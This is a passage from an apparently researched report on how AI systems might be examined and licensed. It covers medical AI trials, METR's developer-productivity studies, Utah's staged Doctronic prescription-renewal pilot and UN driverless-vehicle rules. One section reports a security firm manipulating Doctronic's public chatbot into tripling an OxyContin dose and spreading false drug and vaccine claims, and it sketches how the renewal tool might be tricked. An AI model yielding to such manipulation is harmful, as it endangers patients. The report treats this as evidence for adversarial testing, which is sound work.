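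After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the direction of the result reversed, and the AI group had 23% lower odds of failure (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). Adjustment could reverse the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at clinics like that one, the raw percentages make the assistant look worse than it is. The trial's best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the interval runs from 13 fewer to 1 more, so there may have been no benefit.

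The trial did find that reviewers of 2,000 visits were significantly more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the assistant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this finding in its headline, though it was a secondary outcome. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and ignored the rest. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified only 28% of the time, which suggests that, as in Oxford, users often failed to use the model's good advice.

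Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician called Njeri, who credits the assistant with catching a child's illness. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Such cases may well be real but too rare to show up in a trial of this size. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

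### Experienced programmers

In METR's trial with programmers, what people believed about an AI tool differed from what it did for them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. This let the researchers compare each developer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers mattered less. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

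The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in an earlier trial with 96 Google engineers, who were about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. Those engineers all did a task the researchers had set, while METR's developers worked on code they knew very well, which may leave less for an AI tool to add. METR (2025) also had to reconcile the slowdown with its own finding that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The two results are compatible because a model can do many tasks alone and still slow down an expert who has to explain the task and check the work.

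*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes a new trial that METR began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up rather than slowing them down, but considers the estimates unreliable. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) reports that developers had become so dependent on AI that they refused to work without it.

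A trial can miss a large benefit if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If developers keep the first kind out of the trial because they don't want to risk having to do them by hand, the trial will find no effect. Examiners could face the same problem with any popular system, which is a reason to hold trials before a system goes on general sale. After that, they may only be able to compare a new version with the old one.

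### How the designs compare

| Trial | Participants | Realism | Main outcome | Models | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 1,298 members of the public | Invented illnesses | Conditions named and action chosen | Three models from 2024 | About £2,900 in pay |
| SymptomAI | 13,917 app users | Real symptoms, no effect on treatment | Accuracy of the chatbot's diagnoses | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Over 250 hours of clinicians' grading |
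| Penda, first study | 106 clinicians | Ordinary care | Errors in the notes | GPT-4o | Doctors' grading of 5,666 visits |
| Penda, second trial | 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients | Ordinary care | Treatment failure within 14 days | GPT-4o | $0.04 per patient for the model, plus follow-up |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 developers | Their own work | Time per task | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | About $74,000 in pay |

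METR's figure is based on about 490 hours of work at $150 an hour. None of the costs includes the researchers' own time, which was probably the largest expense in the Oxford trial.

Realistic trials need many participants, mainly because bad outcomes are rare in real life. Every Oxford participant faced a decision with a right answer, but only about 1 in 50 of Penda's patients had a treatment failure. Randomising clinicians raises the number needed, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With about 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, the second trial's 9,347 analysed patients would be equivalent to about 4,900 independent ones.

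All of these models are out of date. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in 2026, and Penda's second trial came out about a year after its last enrolment. An examiner can't assume that the size of an effect will carry over to a new model, whether the old result was good or bad. The reasons for an effect may last longer, since people will presumably keep leaving out symptoms until they are prompted.

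### The system alone and the person using it

In the Oxford trial, the models could identify the conditions on their own, which is consistent with their test scores, but the people using them mostly couldn't. An examiner has to decide which of these abilities to certify. If a system acts on its own, as in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, its decisions matter most, though they still depend on what patients tell it. If a system gives advice, the result depends on what people do with the advice, so a high score by the system alone shouldn't be enough to certify it.

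Tests of the system alone are still useful for screening out weak systems and helping to explain a disappointing trial. If a system does well alone but its users do badly, the developer should probably work on how it asks questions and presents its answers before improving its medical knowledge.

The examiner should choose the comparison and the outcome before the trial starts. An adviser that is right 45% of the time might be valuable to people who have nothing else, but not to people who do as well with a search engine. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove safety. If an examiner had decided in advance to tolerate up to 2 extra treatment failures per 1,000 patients, Penda's second trial would have met that standard, because its upper limit was 1 extra. An examiner who required a proven benefit to patients would have had to refuse certification. Agweyu and colleagues hadn't set such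 a limit, and they warn that their trial can't rule out rare harms.

Users' opinions are a poor substitute for a measured outcome. All the Penda clinicians who answered a survey said the assistant had improved their care, and the doctors who graded their notes broadly agreed. But the developers in METR's trial were just as positive about their tools, even though the tools had slowed them down.

The certificate should also cover the conditions that made the system work. Penda's assistant achieved little in its first month, so a clinic that installs it without training or follow-up can't count on the later results. The examiner could require both, just as an aircraft's clearance assumes a qualified pilot.

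Collecting the data for Oxford's trial took only eight weeks, so examiners could repeat a similar trial for each major version of an AI system that advises the public. They could use the results to decide which systems are ready for a trial with people who are actually ill.

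## Supervised deployment in stages

Staged autonomy is a middle option between refusing a system and letting it work alone. The system does the job for real users, and at first a supervisor checks every decision before it takes effect. If the decisions are good enough, the supervisor checks them afterwards instead, and later checks only a sample. The evidence comes from the job itself, so the examiner has to extrapolate less. But each time the supervisor relaxes the checks, users are exposed to errors that were too rare to turn up earlier.

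### Drug trials and military licences

Alex London and David Danks proposed a staged scheme for self-driving cars in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They doubted that a single test against fixed standards could cover the range of situations a car would meet, and took drug approval as their model. A drug company starts with laboratory and animal studies, gives the drug to a few volunteers, runs larger trials, and watches for side effects once the drug is on sale. A self-driving car would start in simulators and on closed tracks, then drive on real roads in a few limited settings, and the regulator would allow more settings as evidence accumulated.

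The analogy is weaker in two respects. Large drug trials usually have a control group. A staged release usually doesn't, so it shows how often supervisors object to the system but not whether people are better off with it. A drug also stays the same from one phase to the next, while a developer can change software every week.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that advises the US Department of Defense, addressed machines that keep learning after delivery in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), by Tate, Grier and colleagues. A one-off acceptance test suits such machines badly, so the framework treats them more like human trainees. A licence permits particular tasks under particular conditions, based on all the evidence so far, and the authorities can extend it as more evidence comes in.

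Neither idea specifies how much evidence is enough for the next step. Utah has had to decide this for a system that renews prescriptions.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company that runs a public health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

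The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025. For 12 months, Utah agrees not to enforce certain licensing laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its safety plan. The contract expressly disclaims endorsement or approval, so it is not a competence certificate, though in practice it comes close to one. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that a machine now has what amounts to a medical licence, in a story carried by ABC News as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

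A patient confirms that she is in Utah, proves her identity and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). Under the contract, she also photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database. The AI then asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

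The system may renew only about 190 common medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The contract relaxes supervision in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Measures added in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
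| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | AI's approval rate, doctors' agreement with the AI, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Requests by patients and pharmacists for a doctor |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, speed |

None of these measures has a pass mark. A contract could have allowed phase two to begin only if doctors agreed with at least 95% of renewals and found no serious errors. Without such a rule, officials have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results, with the company waiting, and may be tempted to accept whatever it achieved. The AI's approval rate is also an odd measure of readiness, because a system that approved every request would get a perfect score.

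The contract doesn't require the AI to pass an exam before its first patient. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Even if the figures are right, diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking a medicine.

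### What 250 patients can show

Early reports disagreed about how long phase one would last. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* said that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the AI would handle that class alone. The contract settles the question by referring to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", with no separate count for each class. It then requires doctors to review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they are made.

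The contract lists medicines in at least nine classes, from cardiovascular drugs to eye treatments, so the version in the press would have required at least 2,250 checks in advance instead of about 250.

An examiner can work out what a clean record proves with the rule of three. Suppose a system makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that it makes none in *n* independent cases is:

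(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 1.2%. With none in 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3%. One serious error in 250 cases would raise the upper limit from about 1.2% to about 1.9%.

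A rate of 1.2%, which is close to the worst case, would mean about 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients, whose medicines no doctor checks in advance. But a system with an error rate of 0.5% would have a 29% chance of getting through 250 cases without a serious error, and it would then make about five in phase two.

The contract is also somewhat unclear about which cases count towards the 250. If a patient whom the AI refers to a doctor counts as "processed", and the AI refers 28% of them, only about 180 of the 250 cases test its decisions to renew. Even if the AI made no errors in those 180 cases, its true error rate could still be 1.7%.

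These limits apply to the average patient. With 190 medicines and 250 patients, most medicines will come up once or twice, or not at all. If five of the patients take blood thinners and the AI handles all five correctly, its error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%. Counting each class separately would have helped, but waiting for enough patients on rare medicines would have made the pilot very slow. A faster solution is to keep checking the AI's decisions about the riskiest medicines in advance and relax supervision only for the others.

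Reviewing a sample in phase three is a weak way to find rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals in a month and makes 10 serious errors. A reviewer who checks a random 5% of renewals will miss all 10 errors about 60% of the time, and one who checks 10% will miss them all about 35% of the time. Over a year the reviewer would very probably find some, but by then the AI would have made about 120. The contract's quarterly analysis of cases referred to doctors doesn't solve this problem, because the most important errors are in cases the AI didn't refer.

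Whether 0.3% is an acceptable limit depends partly on how often doctors make serious errors when they renew prescriptions. According to Utah's own analysis, precise national data on how carefully doctors review each renewal are limited. The pilot could have produced some data on this by sending a random sample of the same requests to ordinary clinics.

### Did doctors agree in 91% or 97% of cases?

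In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor, for example because a patient needed new laboratory tests. Some press accounts said doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and others said 97%. Both figures are correct, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which describes the state's data sheet.

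The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information. A second doctor then reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. The approximate figures per 1,000 requests are as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
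| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted the renewal as it stood | 22 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought this too cautious | 87 |

An examiner should use 91% as the rate of agreement. The second doctors saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so their opinions could only raise the figure. If they had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals, they would probably have questioned some. The 97% figure is still useful because it suggests that many of the objections came from differences between doctors. A slide in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

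That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the seriousness of the disagreements matters more than their number. Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient should have a blood test first, which is a matter of judgement, but both would reject a dangerous combination of medicines. A system could agree with each of them 91% of the time and still make errors that neither would make. The state's page on the pilot, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported after about three months that Doctronic had rated all the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

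Doctronic supplied those ratings, and its own physicians did the reviewing. Even honest reviewers may give their employer's AI the benefit of the doubt. The state has started an independent review. In a letter to the medical board, the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. That condition seems reasonable, because mistakes are easy to find only in phase one.

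The independent reviewers could learn more if they decided each case before seeing the AI's recommendation. They could also add some deliberately wrong renewals to the queue and count how many the company's doctors catch. In Google's study of g-AMIE, evaluators approved the supervising doctor's decision in only half the cases, so a doctor's signature doesn't prove that a decision was right.

The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare. If it had included 250 requests, 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from about 87% to 95%.

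### What the doctors couldn't see

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent diagnosis, the AI and the doctor could agree on the wrong answer, and the agreement rate would not show the error. People who used chatbots in the Oxford trial left out important symptoms, and patients renewing a prescription have an extra reason to leave things out, since they want the medicine.

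The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, lists what the system misses without a patient's full health record. The Surescripts database shows which medicines a patient has collected. A full record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new pregnancy, an allergic reaction, or a hospital's decision to stop a medicine that still looks active in the database.

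The state considered whether to require access to a full record or a free video appointment before any renewal, to encourage one or the other, or to change nothing. The memorandum recommends encouraging them and having Doctronic record why patients decline. By one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a requirement might exclude the people the pilot is supposed to help. The memorandum also notes that pharmacists in most states can already issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and that busy clinics often approve renewals without looking closely at recent tests.

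Patients come to harm when they can't get their medicines, so the state is right to consider the harm of refusing renewals. But two of its arguments for the softer option are weak. One is that doctors check every renewal in phase one, which will no longer be true in phase three. The other is that the list already excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, yet the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests for three drugs that were on the list. It would require current results before the AI renews two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug.

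Under the proposed rules for blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and send the case to a doctor after any worrying answer. Patients would also see a doctor after about 90 days. The memorandum would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The state's later presentation to the medical board lists one drug as removed and clearer rules for certain others.

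These useful changes came from doctors and pharmacists reading the list of medicines. A review of 250 cases would probably not have shown that flecainide was a bad choice, because very few of the patients would have been taking it.

### A test by attackers

Observing honest patients also gives a regulator little evidence of what dishonest ones could do. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, said it had manipulated Doctronic's chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin, giving false information about methamphetamine and spreading false claims about vaccines. Mindgard warned Doctronic in January, and Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported the findings in March.

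Mindgard tested the public chatbot, not the renewal tool, which can't increase a dose or prescribe OxyContin, a controlled substance. The attack therefore doesn't show that anyone could have obtained opioids through the pilot. Utah's office replied that the tool's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that it has hard stops against dispensing controlled substances.

But typical users don't attack a system. A more relevant test would check whether someone could get the renewal tool to keep renewing a permitted medicine that a doctor had stopped, perhaps with a photograph of an old bottle and a few false answers. The check against Surescripts should catch some such attempts, though the state admits that a stopped prescription can still look active there. Phase one can't settle this either, because few of the first 250 patients are likely to try. An examiner needs to hire people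 to attack the renewal tool itself before relaxing the checks.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, asking it to suspend the programme immediately. The signatories complained that they had heard of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that each refill requires a doctor to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works.

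The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The system would have to show consistent safety in each phase before the next began, and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The response also said that the board should not have written such a letter outside a public meeting.

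The board dealt with that point at its next public meeting, on 21 May, when those present voted unanimously to ratify the letter (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). It also approved a practice plan for a clinician who had recently returned to work under supervision. After her supervisor described how he reviewed her charts, the board moved her to quarterly check-ins. Its members clearly accept that supervision can loosen as a good record builds up. They objected to who was deciding, and on what evidence. ABC News reported in July that the five people overseeing the pilot were AI specialists and that none was a doctor.

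The state's reply is convincing about phase one, because patients should be about as safe as they are at an ordinary telehealth company if a doctor approves every renewal. But the reply doesn't answer the board's concern about later phases, in which no doctor would make the reassessment that the board considers essential. The advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), arguing that renewals are not an administrative exercise that can safely be treated as low risk.

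Relations have since improved. The board invited outside experts to a meeting in June, and Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the two bodies had set up a joint working group.

### The position in autumn 2026

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one, though the company had expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Either it had attracted fewer than 250 patients or the state was holding it back. In the second case, the state deserves credit for the delay.

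Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals. The state also promised the board in a letter that a doctor would review each prescription soon after it was issued. Unless the state has formally amended the plan, as the contract allows, the stricter version applies. A 10% sample of 1,000 cases would be only 100, and finding no errors in them would still leave an error rate of 3% possible, which is a looser limit than phase one provides.

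The contract's 12 months ended in late October, although Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year. Patients have arrived slowly, so the contract's length may limit the evidence more than the phases do.

The state has also approved other systems. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots in October by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion's system renews prescriptions for mental health conditions. Nolla's is allowed to issue first prescriptions, including for acne, in a programme that also has three stages, according to Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*. In a presentation, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

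Running several pilots at once is fine if each must be shown to work. But Doctronic's results are no evidence about Nolla's system, which uses different software for a harder task. The state is also extending the approach before learning whether the first pilot worked. It said in the spring that it had no robust evidence yet that Doctronic's pilot benefited patients, because it had left most of those measurements to later phases.

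### Does software learn anything from going slowly?

Sivak and Schoettle object to graduated licences for self-driving cars because practice in easy conditions won't give a car an ability it lacks. The same objection would seem to apply to Utah's phases. If a system is either ready for the job or not, gradual exposure only delays finding out whether it is.

The argument is fairly strong against schemes that move from easy work to hard work. A year of safely renewing blood-pressure tablets is little evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners. Utah's phases instead keep the job the same and change how closely doctors watch. They are worthwhile even if the system never improves, because their purpose is to inform the examiner, who starts with very little idea of how often the system fails and knows considerably more after 1,250 patients.

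Supervised deployment also teaches the developer. After doctors judged 31% of the AI's referrals too cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This is sensible in itself, since needless referrals waste doctors' time and make patients wait. But according to the state's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, caution is welcome in a new system and officials "aren't rushing" to reduce it.

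Software that a company has tuned to approve more requests is in effect a different candidate, whereas a doctor who has worked safely for three years usually stays safe when she learns something new. The new version will approve the kind of borderline case that the old one sent to a doctor, so the old version's clean record is little evidence of how safely the new one handles those cases. If the company makes such a change after 200 patients, the next 50 will complete phase one, but even if none of them suffers a serious error, the new version's rate of serious errors could still be as high as 6%.

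The contract encourages "continuous improvement" and has no rule about restarting the count. If the count restarted after every small correction, no system would ever finish. An examiner could instead run the old and new versions on all the earlier cases and have doctors review those where the decisions differ, such as requests that the new version approves but the old one referred. It would make sense to restart the count whenever the company replaces the underlying model.

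According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, warns that once a system is established, vendors may make significant changes to it without the scrutiny that the original version received.

### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

Several writers want to go beyond one-off agreements like Utah's and create a licence for medical AI. Bakul Patel, who formerly led digital health at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and David Blumenthal, a former national coordinator for health information technology, have suggested regulating generative AI in medicine more like a clinician than a device. A system would have to pass an exam, practise under supervision and be retested periodically. In November 2025, Bressman and colleagues made a similar case for licensing. Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should meet standards as rigorous as those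 for human doctors.

Utah is considering a similar approach. Its presentation to the medical board lists "physician licensure" as one of four possible long-term models. Under this model, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. The other three keep AI under a doctor's oversight, rely on structured clinical trials, or monitor a system throughout its life for bias and declining performance.

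| Scheme | Before practice | Supervised practice | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human doctor in the United States | Medical school and national exams | Residency | Continuing education and possible discipline |
| Doctronic's contract | Experts review the plan, no exam | 1,250 patients | Monthly samples and an annual review |
| Patel and Blumenthal | Exam | Yes | Periodic retesting |
| Utah's "physician licensure" model | FDA evaluates the training | "Digital residency" | Enforcement by the state |

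These proposals mainly add a test before the first patient to Utah's contract. An exam could cover dangers, such as a medicine's risks in pregnancy, that might not come up among 250 real cases. But most leading models already pass medical exams, so a general exam would exclude few of them. A test written for the job would be more useful. For renewals, it could include invented patients on each of the 190 medicines, some of whom should not get a refill.

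The proposals also differ over who should issue the licence. States license doctors, while the federal government regulates medical devices, and an AI system that prescribes resembles both. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has drafted a model act for states, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Bergman has proposed a federal office instead.

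A federal licence could avoid repeating supervised trials in each state. The same version of the software would work identically in Utah and Idaho, so a second trial would add little unless the patients or the medical records differed. State pilots limit the number of people a mistake affects and let states try different rules. One compromise would be a national exam and a shared record of supervised cases, with each state deciding how much autonomy to allow.

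Critics doubt that the comparison with doctors holds. According to the Utah Medical Board's June *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the Federation of State Medical Boards told the board that its guidance covers AI as a tool that assists a clinician, and that it has written none for autonomous use. The Utah Medical Association said at the same meeting that AI should not replace care. The maturity objection to driving tests for machines also applies here, since new doctors have spent years with patients before qualifying.

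Supporters can reply that a licence for one narrow task doesn't require a doctor's general ability, and that software is in some ways easier to examine than a person. An examiner can give it thousands of test cases overnight, read its complete records and retest it every month, which wouldn't be practical with a human resident. This argument seems right for renewing prescriptions for low-risk medicines. It is less convincing for a general licence to practise medicine, because nobody has yet shown how to examine software for one.

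Doctors and AI systems also differ in how they can be disciplined. A doctor who makes a serious mistake may lose her licence and her income, and patients can sue her. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Yet its terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot.

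Taking away a licence would also have to work differently. A suspended doctor stops treating patients, but if a state suspended one version of an AI system, the company could release a slightly different version the next day and apply again. The state would therefore have to require the company, as a licence condition, to show that it had fixed the fault. The state would also need to identify every patient whose prescription the faulty version had renewed. Doctronic's contract at least makes this possible, because it requires the company to log every decision its system makes.

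## Approval of driverless vehicles, service records and updates

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for approving driverless vehicles. They are the most complete multi-part scheme for any AI system so far. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving software. It must also show that its test tools are credible, test the software in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor its vehicles in service. A safety case combines this evidence.

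*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the rules come in two parallel versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of one treaty, such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it and one member's approval counts in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries outside that treaty, including the United States, Canada and China.

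### Yielding to a pedestrian

The rules describe good driving in general terms. Under the January draft, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to whatever matters for the driving task. The draft gives no distances or success rates, so the manufacturer has to turn these requirements into testable criteria.

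Suppose a company wants approval for a car that drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), including at night and in rain. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops from top speed in about 21 metres. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 26 metres. To stop in time on a wet road, it must detect a pedestrian starting to cross from at least 26 metres away. The evidence might look like this.

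| Part of the scheme | Hypothetical evidence on yielding | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Auditors trace a reported near miss to the engineer responsible for fixing it | A fault that nobody reported |
| Credibility of test tools | Simulated braking matches braking on a wet track | Unrealistic pedestrians |
| Simulation | Thousands of crossings at different speeds, distances and light levels | Errors in the simulated cameras |
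| Track tests | The car stops for a dummy that steps out in the rain | Behaviour that a dummy can't imitate |
| Road tests | The car copes with people who hesitate or wave it on | Rare and dangerous crossings |
| Monitoring in service | The company investigates collisions and emergency braking | Pedestrians the car never noticed |

The credibility check matters because the company will probably run most of its tests in the simulator. If the simulator uses dry-road braking in all weather, it will show the car stopping safely for someone 23 metres ahead in the rain, when the real car would hit that person at about 20 km/h.

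In the safety case, the company claims that its car yields to pedestrians without unreasonable risk. It breaks this claim into four smaller ones: the car detects pedestrians at 26 metres in all permitted conditions, predicts which of them will cross, brakes in time, and slows down if dirt blocks a camera. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

A reviewer should also look for missing claims. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may be only 10 metres from the car when she first becomes visible. On a wet road, the car can stop in that distance only if it is already travelling at less than about 28 km/h. The four claims above don't rule out a car that passes parked vans at 50 km/h.

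According to Sandhu and colleagues, once a driverless car is in service, its manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Critical events include collisions and emergency manoeuvres. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not brake for her, so if she jumps back in time, there may be no event to report. The manufacturer could find some of these cases by having people review a random sample of video.

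### A competent and careful driver

The UN rules require automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". The British government's consultation on its own safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says this is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered the standard too low for a machine. Others said that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

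The existing standard is hard to measure too. Under draft guidance on the rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determined what a competent and careful driver does. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour, or do both. The guidance does not favour any of these approaches.

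The choice of standard can change the result. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road outside a school, a reference driver who takes one second to react would need about 28 metres to stop. A car that hits the pedestrian has therefore done no worse than the reference. A reference driver who reacts in half a second would have stopped in time, so the same car fails. An examiner who assesses behaviour might ignore both reaction times and question the car's speed outside a school.

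Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use for human drivers to assess driverless vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a competent and careful driver as someone good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. This would give assessors a real group of people to compare vehicles with, but it doesn't establish how often those people make mistakes.

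### Legal status

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

The Global Technical Regulation doesn't bind anyone directly. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't. Transport Canada has said that Canada must write national rules that include at least part of the text. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" won't copy the regulation into law.

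China is writing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In Britain, a vehicle will need approval under the technical rules and a separate authorisation confirming it can drive itself safely and legally.

### Safety cases or pass marks

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar choice for lawmakers, who can either list the measurements that prove a vehicle safe enough, or define "safety" and "risk" precisely and let manufacturers use those definitions to argue that their vehicles are safe.

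One reason to avoid fixed marks is that Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles, and a test that suits a slow shuttle would be a poor measure of a lorry on a motorway. Developers can also tune a vehicle to a published test, which is why the University of Michigan's researchers randomised their test. A safety case requires the manufacturer to look for the dangers of its own design, including ones that no regulator has thought of. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports safety cases for this reason, but also wants independent reviewers and public summaries.

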